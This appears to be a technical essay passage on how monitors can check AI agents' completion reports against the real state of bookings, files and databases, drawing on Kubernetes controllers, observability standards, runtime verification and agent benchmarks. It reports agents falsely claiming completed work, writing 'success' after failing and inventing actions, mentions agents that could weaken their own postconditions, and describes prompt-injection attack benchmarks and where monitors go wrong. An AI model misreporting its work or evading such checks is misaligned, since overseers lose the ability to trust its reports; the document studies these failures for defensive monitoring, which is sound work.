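One crash bug closely resembles a false completion report. To enlarge a disk from 10 to 15 gigabytes, the RabbitMQ controller first writes "15" into its record of the current size and only then requests the larger disk. Sieve crashed it between the two steps. After the restart, the controller compared the desired size with its own record and found 15 in both places, so it did nothing and the disk stayed at 10 gigabytes.

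Outdated views caused the most bugs, and some of those bugs did permanent damage. In one test, a user shuts down a MongoDB database and creates a new one with the same name. Sieve then connects the controller to a server that still shows the old database as marked for deletion. The controller deletes the new database's programs and storage because it compares names instead of unique identifiers. The next pass of the loop will use accurate information, but it can't restore the data.

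Sieve found 28 of the 46 bugs by comparing final states. It found 17 more only by counting how often the controller had created and deleted each object. In one of these, a controller working from old data deleted the component that passes customers' requests to a database, then recreated it once its data was current. The final state was correct, but customers had lost access in the meantime. Searching the logs for errors revealed five of the bugs, only one of which the other two checks had missed.

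These numbers count the faults Sieve could provoke and don't measure how often they occur in normal operation, where a badly timed crash may be very rare. One bug required a crash within a 0.7-millisecond window. Still, developers had confirmed 35 of the bugs and fixed 22 by the time of publication, and only 8 of Sieve's 227 reported test failures were false alarms. Work on Anvil later found another crash bug in a ZooKeeper controller that Sieve had already tested, so the total is incomplete.

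*Garen* (2026) examines 51 such consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and finds many still unresolved, partly because maintainers rejected fixes that would slow the system down or break existing uses. It proposes making each pass of the loop all-or-nothing. FriendliAI, the company behind the system, reports in its post *Rethinking AI Inference Kubernetes Cluster Consistency with Atomic State Reconciliation* (2026) that this resolved 18 previously unfixed bugs and added less than 3% overhead.

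### The same loop for an agent's task

Fussell (2026), in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question*, compares the controller to a goal-directed agent that has no probabilistic decision step. The comparison is useful, but an agent that copied the controller in every respect would also write its own status. Kubernetes can let controllers do this because ordinary code computes their status by counting pods. The readiness probe is a better pattern for a language model, because the kubelet tests the program and records the result.

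The task's postconditions serve as the spec, and the monitor writes the status. The agent can read both but can't change either, because an agent that could edit the postconditions could make a task "complete" by weakening them. The monitor treats the agent's completion report as a hint that it's a good time to check the environment.

```
check(task):                        # after each report, and on a timer
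    g = task.generation             # goes up when the user changes the request
    for each postcondition C of task:
        state = read the record that C is about
        if the read failed:         verdict = undecided
        else if C(state) = 1:       verdict = true
        else if time remains:       verdict = undecided
        else:                       verdict = false
        status[C] = (verdict, g)
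    if task.generation > g:         check again now
    else if any verdict is false:   return the task to the agent
    else if all are true:           close the task
    else:                           check again in 30 seconds
```

The wording of the report doesn't affect the outcome. If the agent says it added the quiet-room request but the list is still empty when time runs out, the task goes back to the agent. If the agent apologises that the update failed when it actually went through, the monitor closes the task, and nobody adds the request again. If the agent crashes without reporting, the timer starts the check. If a traveller asks for a quiet room and then also wants a high floor, the generation number prevents a verdict on the first request from counting for the second.

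The loop checks only what the task required. If the agent also reports that it waived a cancellation fee, no postcondition covers that claim, so a monitor of completion reports has to derive some of its checks from the claims in the report.

The bugs Sieve found suggest how such a monitor could go wrong. It might read a copy of the booking database that lags behind, or look up a traveller by name and find a booking that the traveller has since cancelled and replaced. Reading from the main database and using the booking's unique reference would avoid both errors. The monitor should also read the field that affects the traveller's stay, not the agent's own note of its progress, which could be as wrong as the RabbitMQ controller's "15". If the agent cancels a booking and makes a new one just to add the request, the final state looks right even though the traveller may have lost a discount. Counting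 creations and deletions, as Sieve does, would reveal the replacement.

### Where the analogy weakens

The loop works best for state that lasts and that the agent can safely set again, such as a booking entry, a file's contents or a ticket's status. The postcondition also has to describe a state. Checking that "the list contains exactly one quiet-room request" exposes a duplicate, whereas an agent that repeats an instruction to add a request will add a duplicate each time.

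For most agent tasks, it seems safer to stop enforcing the postconditions once the task closes, even when the state is meant to last, and to report later changes to a person. In Kubernetes, people who want a different result change the spec. A hotel clerk who moves the traveller to another room and deletes the request changes the booking directly, and probably doesn't know that the monitor has a spec. If the loop were still running, it would have the agent restore the request, and the clerk and the agent could keep undoing each other's work. Sun and colleagues found such a conflict in Kubernetes, where a naming error made the specs of two RabbitMQ installations keep overwriting the same record.

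Sending an email is harder to fit into the loop because the desired result is that the email was sent once. Li's simulated mail service has a 120-second lag, so a loop that checked for the email every 30 seconds and resent it whenever it was missing would send four copies before the first appeared. Waiting longer would prevent the duplicates, but only if the service shows sent messages at all.

Kubernetes partly handles one-off work with a record called a Job. The Job's desired state is that the work is complete, and when it is, a controller marks the Job as Finished. This turns an event into lasting state that the control loop can read. But if a Job's program is supposed to send an email and exits normally without sending it, the Job is still marked as Finished. The program could also send the email and crash before recording that it did, and a restart may then send it again. Preventing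 the duplicate requires support from the mail service, such as an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request.

Detecting a mismatch after an irreversible action may be too late. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, a later pass can detect the error and request the money back, but it can't guarantee its return. Eventually stable reconciliation is the wrong standard for payments and deletions because it permits any number of mistakes before the system settles. Such actions need a check beforehand, like the rule that the RabbitMQ controller must never reduce the number of servers.

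The loop also needs a declared goal. Kubernetes users have to fill in a spec, and the system adds default values so that the record contains the full desired state. A traveller who asks an agent to "sort out my trip" has supplied no such spec. If nobody turns that request into postconditions, the pseudocode above has no verdicts to collect, so "all are true" holds trivially and the monitor closes the task without checking anything. A working version would have to treat an empty list of verdicts as undecided.

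## What must be recorded, and by whom?

A monitor can test a postcondition only if it has a record to read. Engineers already collect detailed records of running software, mostly to find out why it is slow or broken. Whether a monitor can also use those records to check a claim such as "I have added your request" depends on what they contain and which program wrote them.

### Logs, metrics and distributed traces

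A log is a list of timestamped entries, each describing one event, such as an update to a booking. A metric is a number that engineers track over time, such as failed requests per minute. A distributed trace follows one request through all the programs that handle it. It consists of one span per operation, each with a name, a start and end time, and labelled values called attributes. Engineers call a system observable if they can infer its internal condition from the outside. Logs, metrics and traces help, but *Distributed Systems Observability* warns that merely having them does not make a system observable.

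OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names and formats for these records so that tools from different companies can read them. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform in October 2026. However, the software company TrueFoundry notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI still had the status "Development" on 21 August 2026, with no official release.

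OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what the span for a tool call should contain.

| Information | Requirement |
|---|---|
| That the operation is a tool call | Required |
| Type of error | Required if the call ended in an error |
| Name of the tool | Recommended |
| Identifier of the call, type and description of the tool | Recommended if available |
| Arguments the agent sent | Opt-in |
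| Result the tool returned | Opt-in |

"Opt-in" means that the span leaves out the arguments and results unless an operator turns on their recording, because they may contain sensitive information. The details may have changed, since OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice, directs readers to a newer location for the conventions. But OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an introduction for developers, also describes full tool calls and results as opt-in.

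### A complete trace of the quiet room

Suppose the agent uses a faulty booking tool that confirms updates without saving them. With the tool names from Microsoft's task, the distributed trace might look like this.

| Tool call | In the span by default | Added if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `get_booking` | No error | The booking reference and an empty list |
| `modify_booking` | No error | The quiet-room request and a confirmation |
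| `update_ticket` | No error | The new status, "solved" |

Every call has a span that follows the conventions, but the list in the booking is still empty. The conventions have no attribute for the state of the environment after a call. The empty list would appear in the trace only if the agent looked up the booking again and the operator had turned on the recording of results.

Some simpler failures are also not visible in the default spans. When Microsoft sorted failed runs by cause, an average of 12.1% involved a tool call that worked but changed the wrong record or entered the wrong value. Without the call's arguments, these runs look the same as correct ones. In another 2.5% of failures, the agent never attempted the required change, which can be seen even in a default trace because the span for that change is missing.

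Agents now also write some of the code that produces these records. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a team of agents that adds such code to software frameworks. A tool called Weaver checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code. Weaver's check can find a missing or misnamed attribute, but it does not compare the record with an actual booking.

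### Why success at every step is not enough

Adding more detail to each span would not solve the problem. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why, using the example of a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network in small packets. B reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. A's disk may return wrong data, a program may make a copying error, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash partway through.

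Saltzer and colleagues recommend a check at the end of the transfer rather than strengthening each step separately. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a number computed from the contents that almost always changes if the contents do. After writing the file, B reads it back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. The transfer counts as complete only if the two numbers match. A network that guarantees perfect delivery removes only one of the dangers, so the program still needs the final check.

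"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at M.I.T., where computers called gateways connected several local networks. The system verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

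A tool's confirmation, like the checksum on a single hop, covers one stretch of the path and nothing after it. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, acknowledged every message it delivered, but applications found little use for this. They needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and delivery didn't guarantee that. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the target application can give the useful acknowledgment, "I did it" or "I didn't". The faulty booking tool shows that even that acknowledgment can be wrong, so it matters that computer B reads the file back from its disk.

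More reliable tools save work because fewer runs have to be repeated. If each of 20 tool calls succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed in only about 82% of runs. Even with better tools, the booking must still be checked at the end.

The same argument applies to duplicates. A network can discard extra copies of a message that it created itself. But if a user gets no reply and submits the request again, the network treats the second request as a new message. An agent that repeats a payment after a timeout creates the same problem, unless both calls include the same idempotency key.

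The file transfer has one advantage over most agent tasks, in that the checksum settles in advance what a correct result is.

### When a service looks healthy from the inside

It is risky for a monitor to trust a booking service's confirmations just because the service passes its health checks. *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024), a talk about Microsoft's Azure cloud, explains that major cloud breakdowns tend to come from subtle faults, called gray failures, rather than outright crashes. In a gray failure, applications suffer from a problem that the system's own failure detectors, such as a readiness probe, may miss.

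*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a ZooKeeper installation in which the lead server appeared healthy because it kept exchanging heartbeats with the other servers, but clients could not write any data.

The clients had the evidence, since their requests were timing out. Programs often handle such errors by retrying or closing the connection, without reporting them. Huang and colleagues built a system called Panorama to collect this evidence. A tool automatically finds the places in the source code where one component calls another and inserts code that reports successes and errors. Each report includes the observer, the component it observed, the time and the operation. Panorama summarises the reports from each observer and then takes a majority across observers, so that a single faulty component can't cause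 a healthy one to be judged unhealthy.

To test Panorama, Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 gray failures that had occurred in real installations of four systems. Panorama detected each one within 7 seconds. Three kinds of existing detector together caught one of the 15 within five minutes, and took 86 seconds to do so. Panorama slowed the systems by less than 3%. In 25 hours of normal operation it produced 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 were "unhealthy", all in the first 22 seconds while the system was starting up.

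All 15 failures had caused severe disruption, such as the failure of every write request, so there were many errors to collect. But if a booking tool loses one update in a thousand and confirms it anyway, users see no error to report, and someone has to notice that the entry is missing.

Panorama's first version missed one of the failures for a similar reason. Part of a ZooKeeper server had stopped working, but the part that sent it requests only added them to a queue, and this always succeeded. Panorama therefore collected evidence of success. Huang and colleagues changed it to mark such requests as pending until there is evidence that the work is complete, and to treat a buildup of pending requests as a sign of failure. If a booking tool confirms an update as soon as it has queued it, a monitor can likewise leave the verdict undecided until the entry appears.

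The majority rule had limits too, because agreement among observers is weak evidence when they all have the same problem. One overloaded server that wrongly reported the leader as unhealthy did not change the verdict, but when many servers were overloaded, their wrong reports formed the majority and Panorama judged a healthy leader to be unhealthy.

In the quiet-room case, the useful observers are the programs and people that rely on the booking after the agent has finished with it. If the program that assigns rooms finds no preference in the booking, the agent's report won't get the traveller a quiet room. The agent also uses the booking service, but the monitor can't simply count its reports alongside the other observers' reports, because Panorama assumes that components trust each other and here the monitor has to test the agent's report.

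### Ranking the sources by independence

A record that the agent or an outsider can write to is weak evidence. The sources below are listed roughly from least to most independent of the agent. The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop and passes its tool calls to outside software.

| Source | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes and completion report | The agent's account of its work | Anything the agent misread, skipped or invented |
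| Harness logs | Tool calls and tool responses | Actions that bypass the harness, and updates that a tool confirms but does not save |
| The service's audit log | Requests the service accepted, with accounts and times | Writes that fail after acceptance, and work in other services |
| Operating-system tracing | Files opened, programs started and network connections made on the agent's machine | What a remote database stored, and whether it was the right change |
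| Direct reads with separate credentials | The record as it stands now | Who changed it, its earlier contents, and actions that leave no readable record |

Operating-system tracing is most useful for agents that run programs. A harness log may show only that the agent started a clean-up script, while the operating system can record which files the script deleted. AgentSight, a research tool from 2025, applies such tracing to AI agents. Tracing would add little in the quiet-room example, where the agent's machine only exchanges messages with a remote booking service.

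For direct reads, the monitor should have its own read-only account. If it used the agent's account, the audit log would not distinguish the monitor's activity from the agent's. The monitor would also have the agent's restrictions, such as access to only some of the bookings.

Microsoft's benchmark keeps the two views apart by having the test program collect the final records at the end of a run, through an operation that the agent never sees. The same server runs the booking tool and returns those records, so the evidence is independent of the agent but not of the server's software. That hardly matters in a benchmark with simulated records, but in a real hotel the monitor would do better to read the records that the reception staff use.

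The most independent source isn't always enough on its own. If a direct read finds an empty list, the agent's claim is false at that moment, but the read doesn't show what went wrong. If the harness log contains no update, the agent probably never tried. If the update appears there but not in the audit log, the request may not have reached the system. If the audit log shows the agent's update and then a deletion from a clerk's account, the agent did the work and the clerk undid it. The audit log can show this only if the clerk and the agent have different accounts.

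Several records that agree may be no better than one. The harness log, the distributed trace and the agent's report may all repeat the same tool response, in which case they count as a single piece of evidence.

### What a signed receipt proves

Tool responses are weak evidence partly because an agent can misquote or invent them. A signed receipt addresses this. The service digitally signs its response with a key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The receipt might include the booking reference, the requested change, the response and the time. The agent then has to attach a receipt to each claim about an effect.

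A valid receipt proves that the holder of the key issued exactly that text, so receipts expose an agent that reports a refund without having called the refund tool. Such inventions seem to be a small part of the problem, at least for coding agents, since most of the faulty claims that Yang and colleagues examined exaggerated work the agent had actually done.

The receipt does not prove that the database stored the change, because the faulty booking tool would sign its false confirmation like any other. The receipt also does not prove that the entry is still there an hour later, or that the traveller wanted that change. A missing receipt, like a timeout, does not show whether the change was made. If the harness rather than the service signs the response, the signature shows only what the harness received.

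A service could make its receipts much more informative by reading the booking back before signing, as computer B does with the file. The receipt would then show that the entry was in the booking at a particular time, according to the service.

### What happens when the records lack approvals and times

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well formal rules work on the records that existing benchmarks provide. They replayed recorded runs, without running any agents themselves, and checked them against rules in the logic that MonPoly uses. Some runs came from AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in emails and other content that the agent reads. Others came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which tool calls that look harmless individually cause harm together.

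Each of the five rules requires approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The rule for deletions is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)),

which has the same form as the evidence rule for completion claims.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
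| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The first two results are less impressive when compared with the third. Kekatos and colleagues consider a monitor with so many false alarms suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking actions. STAC has no harmless runs, so we can't tell from its 71.8% whether the rules distinguish attacks from ordinary work.

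The rules flag harmless runs mainly because the records contain almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs has one, so O approved(a) is never true and the rule flags every action of the risky kind. A list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The effect is worst in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate work consists largely of payments and the rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs, along with 97.4% of the successful attacks. The logic and the software worked as intended. MonPoly, its formally verified version and an independently developed monitor all flagged the same 347 STAC attacks.

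Better record-keeping alone would not have produced the approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In STAC, users send further messages, but only 3 of the 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues compared these results with tau-bench, whose policy requires agents to ask before changing a customer's records. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change.

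The records also lack timestamps and preserve only the order of the calls, so they cannot be checked against any rule with a time limit. To demonstrate such a rule, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own timestamped logs and required that data leave the system only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. Without times, a monitor of completion reports could not apply the 30-second deadline to the quiet room, or determine whether the agent looked up the booking a minute or a day before its claim.

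More detailed records allowed more precise rules. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but the rule also flagged fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%. Twenty-five runs is a very small sample, but the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs by many models.

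### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. For the agent's update to the booking, these fields might contain the following.

| Field | Quiet-room example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | The time of the update |
| `actor` | The agent, as opposed to a clerk |
| `tool`, `action` | `modify_booking`, update |
| `object` | The booking reference |
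| `recipient` | Empty here, but the payee in a payment |
| `source` | The traveller's message, which supplied the reference |
| `trust_domain` | How far the monitor should trust that source |
| `approval_id` | The traveller's consent to the change |
| `session_id` | The conversation |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | An empty list in both |

The benchmarks in the study supply the tool and the action, and in some runs the object and the recipient. OpenTelemetry's spans add reliable times, but neither source has the last two fields, the state before and after the action. Those fields would immediately expose the false report about the quiet room, because they would show that the list was the same before and after the agent sent its update.

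Kekatos and colleagues argue that the fields are easy to record because the harness has all of them at the moment of the call, but this is doubtful for `state_after`, since the harness then has only the tool's response. If it fills in the field from a false confirmation, the record will show a quiet-room request that the booking doesn't contain. A program other than the booking tool has to read the booking after the call to fill in the field correctly, and some services take a while to show a change. The record should therefore include the time of the read and the name of the program that did it, so that a monitor can treat an early reading as undecided instead of false.

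## How does a monitor turn a report into checks?

Even a complete event log doesn't show which entry is relevant to which sentence of a report. To check the sentence "I've added your request", a monitor has to work out which record it concerns, what that record should contain and when to read it. Li and colleagues print a full run of the quiet-room task that is useful for following these steps. In it, GPT-5.4 correctly completes the task for a traveller named Marcus Reid.

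### The procedure, applied to one booking

1. Fix the postconditions and take a snapshot. The quiet-room request must end up in the booking, and the support ticket must end up solved. Reid gives his booking reference only when the agent asks for it, so the monitor copies the booking and the ticket just before the agent's first change. At that point the list of special requests is empty and the ticket is open.
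2. Split the report into claims. The agent tells Reid that it has added the request, that the request is free of charge and that the hotel can't guarantee it.
3. Bind each claim to a record and a field. The claim about the request concerns `special_requests` in booking BKG-44935348, and the claim about the cost concerns the price of the same booking.
4. Choose a read-only query. One look-up by booking reference covers both claims.
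5. Decide when to read. The service may need time to show the change, so the monitor sets a deadline and reads again until then if necessary.
6. Compare the result with the claims, the snapshot and the postconditions.
7. Issue a verdict for each claim, with the time and source of the reading.
8. Respond by releasing the report, holding it, returning the task to the agent or calling a person.

| Statement | Field | Before | After | Result |
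|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has added the request | `special_requests` | Empty | "quiet room" | True |
| The request is free | `booking_value` | 410.00 | 410.00 | True |
| The hotel can't guarantee it | None | – | – | A language model compares it with the hotel's policy |
| Not in the report | Ticket status | Open | Solved | Unmentioned effect |

The snapshot matters because "I've added the request" is a claim about a change. If the request had already been in the booking before the agent started, the postcondition would hold even though the agent had added nothing.

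### Finding the claims

Most reports are free text. Patterns like Advani's can detect that a message asserts completion, but they can't identify which booking it concerns. A language model can extract the booking and the field, though it may overlook a claim or misread one.

Smyth and colleagues limit this risk by giving their model judge the list of untouched files but not the transcript, so it has to interpret wording without having to establish what the agent read. Asking about one claim at a time also seems wise, since Mohammadi's judge approved a run with an invented cancellation when told to check the run in general. A vague message such as "All set!" has no field to look up, so the monitor can treat it as a claim that every postcondition holds.

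The alternative is a structured report, in which the agent fills in a form.

```
action: added
record: BKG-44935348
field:  special_requests
value:  quiet room
status: done            # or: not done, unknown
```

If an agent reports by filling in a form, a program can turn the report into a query without interpreting any prose. But a form doesn't make the agent accurate. The AppWorld agents, for example, wrote "success" into a database after failing. A form can also keep agents from reporting problems that have no field. Agents disclosed more failures when Guo and colleagues dropped the fixed answer format from their tasks, so the form should include a field for remarks.

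The traveller will still read a message instead of the form, and the message may contain claims that the form doesn't. A developer can avoid this by having a program write the message from the entries the monitor has confirmed. If the agent writes its own message, the monitor has to search it for such claims, which again requires interpreting free text.

### Looking in the right place

Reid's customer profile listed "quiet room" among his preferences before the conversation began. A monitor that searched all his records for the phrase would have confirmed the agent's claim even if the agent had done nothing.

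The query also has to be as specific as the claim. In another ThinkingBox run, a bank employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for permission to make changes. The agent's attempt fails with an error that the employee already has access, but the agent reports that it has updated the access. A monitor that checks only whether the employee has access would find that they do, so it has to query the level of access to catch the false report.

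A badly chosen query can produce the opposite error. One agent in the benchmark's shop searches for a customer's support tickets by email address and finds none, because the system files tickets under numeric user IDs. A second search, by ID, finds an open ticket. tianpan.co's *No Results Is Not Absence* (2026) gives a rule for support agents that suits monitors too. An agent should not report "no refund on file" unless its search meets several conditions:

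- It covered the authoritative ledger and not a cached copy.
- It looked within the right customer's data.
- It used an account that can see refunds.
- The index was recent enough to include a refund submitted moments ago.

A monitor that can't establish these conditions should return "undecided" when a search comes back empty.

Once a condition has a fixed type, such as "this file exists", checking it takes little computation. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extracts such conditions from the actions that coding agents propose and tests them against the actual files before the action runs. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and the median check took 1.5 milliseconds. Its F1 score of 0.817, which combines false alarms and misses, implies that it missed about 28% of the invalid actions.

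When Shan and colleagues' StateMirror can't tell whether a condition holds, it allows the action and records the uncertainty. This rule makes sense for an action that would usually produce a visible error if the condition were false. It would be too lenient for a completion claim, where the error may stay hidden until check-in.

### Comparing in both directions

Let K be the set of changes that the report claims and Δ the set of changes between the two snapshots. The monitor needs both differences:

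- K \ Δ, the claimed changes that did not happen.
- Δ \ K, the changes that the report never mentions.

In Reid's case, K \ Δ is empty, but Δ \ K contains changes that the closing message doesn't mention. The agent also closed the ticket, rewrote its description and replaced its two tags with four others. The run passed, so these changes were acceptable, and listing them would only have cluttered the message. The monitor should therefore remove from Δ \ K any changes that the postconditions require or that house rules allow. If the agent had also changed the arrival date without reporting it, that change would remain, and somebody should look at it.

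Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a benchmark around Δ. Its 224 tasks use replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program copies every table before and after the run and lists the records that the agent added, deleted or modified. A modified record is a pair (e, e′) for which

key(e) = key(e′) and e ≠ e′,

where key is the record's permanent identifier. For additions and deletions the paper's formulas compare whole records, but a monitor would do better to compare identifiers there too. Otherwise every modified booking would also appear as one deletion and one addition.

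The task's author then states the expected differences as assertions. In Agent-Diff's form, the quiet-room condition might read as follows.

```
diff_type:      updated
entity:         bookings
where:          reference = "BKG-44935348"
                special_requests contains "quiet room"
expected_count: 1
```

Further assertions can forbid changes to anything else. Pysklo and colleagues leave out side effects such as notifications because the agent can't see them, but a traveller would notice an unwanted email.

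A real hotel can't easily compare complete copies of its database, because staff and guests change other bookings all the time. Instead, the monitor can take snapshots of the records named in the agent's tool calls and search the service's audit log for anything else that the agent's account changed.

### When to read

Suppose the agent's update reaches the main database at second 8 and the agent truthfully reports it at second 12. The monitor reads from a copy of the database that runs exactly 20 seconds behind.

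| Read at second | State shown is from second | List in the copy | Verdict if the monitor reads only once | Verdict with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −7 | Empty | False | Undecided |
| 23 | 3 | Empty | – | Undecided |
| 33 | 13 | "quiet room" | – | True |

The monitor wrongly rejects a true claim because of its single reading at second 13. If it returns the task and the agent looks at the same copy, the agent will find an empty list and may add the request again.

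Repeated reading (polling) avoids this, but the monitor has to wait long enough before it returns "false". The deadline rule allows 30 seconds after the claim, so the last moment that counts is second 42. The copy shows that moment only at second 62. If the agent makes its claim at time c, the rule allows d seconds, and the copy lags by at most L seconds, the earliest safe time for a verdict of false is

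c + d + L = 12 + 30 + 20 = 62.

The monitor can judge the claim true as soon as the entry appears. Reading from the main database makes L zero, so the monitor can confirm the claim at second 13. If nobody knows how far a copy can lag, an empty reading never proves that the entry is missing, and the monitor should call a person when its time limit runs out.

The successful reading at second 33 shows the booking as it was at second 13. A clerk could have deleted it at second 20. A verdict should therefore include the time of the state it describes, and the monitor should read the main database again before any irreversible action. ThinkingBox's bookings include the time of their last update. If that time has changed since the monitor's last reading, the monitor has to repeat its check.

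### Who made the change?

Agent-Diff, like ThinkingBox, isolates each run, so every difference between the snapshots comes from the agent. But in a hotel, the monitor needs a record of who made each change, and a booking's own history may not be enough. After the agent's update, the history in Reid's booking shows which field changed and when, but not which account changed it.

Matching changes to the agent by time is also risky. In Reid's run, the booking system dated its update 25 November 2025 and the ticket system dated its update 1 October, although both happened in one conversation. The mismatch is harmless in a simulation, but a monitor that counted only changes dated within the conversation could have rejected correct work. Real clocks usually differ by much less, but a request identifier that the agent's tool sends and the service logs still links a change to the agent more reliably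 than a timestamp does.

If the log shows that a clerk rather than the agent added the request, "the request is in your booking" is true but "I've added it" is false. The difference won't matter to the traveller, but anyone assessing the agent needs both verdicts.

### Ledgers of claims and evidence

A long task can produce dozens of claims, and a ledger links each one to its evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one built for people who review coding agents. The program copies the session's transcript, and a language model then groups the entries into actions, files and checks and connects them with labelled links such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the command or file behind it.

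In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, and the tests passed. The agent then looked up how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final report mentions one passing run, but the ledger shows which run covered which part of the code.

The language model can draw a wrong link, so Kim and colleagues treat the ledger as an aid and keep the original records available to the reviewer. They demonstrate the ledger on two sessions but do not measure how often its links are correct.

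Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, designed a ledger for agents that search for an answer meeting several conditions. For each condition, a language model records whether the evidence satisfies it, refutes it or leaves it unknown. It separately records whether the agent affirms the condition, denies it or doesn't address it. Comparing the two entries reveals four kinds of failure, which would look like this in the quiet-room task:

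- Bare assertion: the agent claims that the request is in the booking without any evidence.
- Overlooked refutation: the agent looks up the booking, gets an empty list and still claims success.
- Stagnation: the agent repeats the same look-up, learns nothing new and stops.
- Premature exit: the agent never deals with the ticket.

Ko and colleagues count even a correct answer as "underverified" if the agent lacked evidence for one of the conditions. Their ledger can therefore expose lucky guesses that a check of the final state would miss. But both ledgers use only evidence the agent received, so a false confirmation from the booking tool would count as support. A monitor can use the same layout and add the results of its own reads of the environment.

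### ThinkingBox as a working example

ThinkingBox carries out most of this procedure. Its 507 tasks come from five fictional organisations: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's support desk. After each run, a program computes a hash of the final database, which works like the checksum in the file transfer, and compares it with the hash of the correct database. If the hashes differ, the program lists the fields that don't match.

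The hash detects any deviation in the data it covers, including a change to an unrelated booking that nobody thought to check. But it requires a complete correct database to compare against, and any free text it covers must match exactly. Assertions about individual fields need less preparation, though they can also be too strict. Microsoft's published assertion requires the entry "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". Reid's agent entered "quiet room", which passed in the benchmark but would fail that assertion.

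Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, a guide to running the benchmark on another platform, lists what is hidden from the agent, including the recorded effects, the assertions' source code and the credentials. The guide also separates infrastructure failures from failed tasks, whereas Li and colleagues count system errors as failed trials. Separating them is better for a monitor, because an unreachable database is not evidence against the agent.

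In 30 of the tasks, a language model also answers a narrow question about the agent's final message, such as the one about the quiet room's availability. In the other 477, the message doesn't affect the result, so an agent that makes the right change and then misreports it will pass.

Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 66.5% of trials, and passed all 20 trials on 241 tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, passed 94% of the tasks at least once but passed all 20 trials on only 68 tasks. Because a model that passes a task once can fail it on another run, one confirmed success is a poor reason to skip the next check.

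The paper sorts failed trials from 14 of the models into four categories and describes one trial from each. These examples show why an agent can fail a task without making a false report.

| Category | Average share of failures | The agent's report in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | False: the agent claims to have updated access after an error |
| No state-changing action | 2.9% | Accurate: the agent gives a ticket's status but doesn't put the ticket on hold, as policy requires |
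| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | Unfinished: the last message is a sentence fragment |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | Accurate: the agent announces a payment extension that the rules forbid |

ThinkingBox measures whether agents complete tasks, so its failure rates can't serve as rates of false claims. Its failed trials do show that a transcript may reveal little about whether the task was completed. Among 79,853 failed trials by 12 models, 84.9% ended with a message that contained the benchmark's end marker and no question. In 67.2%, the agent had also called a tool that changes records, and the last tool response contained no explicit error. Some of these agents may have admitted failure, since an honest admission can also contain the end marker and no question.

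The database comparison found unintended effects in 43.3% of the failed trials and missing effects in 25.4%. A monitor that checked only for the promised changes would miss many of these problems.

### Responding to a verdict

The right response depends partly on how much harm a second attempt could do.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| True | Accept the report and release the message |
| False, and safe to repeat | Return the task with the field, the expected value and the value found |
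| False, and risky to repeat, such as a payment | Hold the report and call a person |
| Undecided before the deadline | Hold the report and read again |
| Undecided after the deadline | Call a person, or release a message stating that the outcome is unconfirmed |
| An unexplained extra effect | Ask the agent to account for it, and call a person if it can't be undone |

Benchmarks hide their assertions from the agent to keep the test fair, but a deployed agent needs to see where its report doesn't match the environment so it can fix the mismatch. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a design in which a check that the agent can't modify determines whether the task is complete. The operator still has to measure how often that check accepts unfinished work.

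In coding agents, these steps can be attached to hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points in a session. LEDGER uses six hook events in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to record what happens. A completion monitor could use the same events to run its checks.

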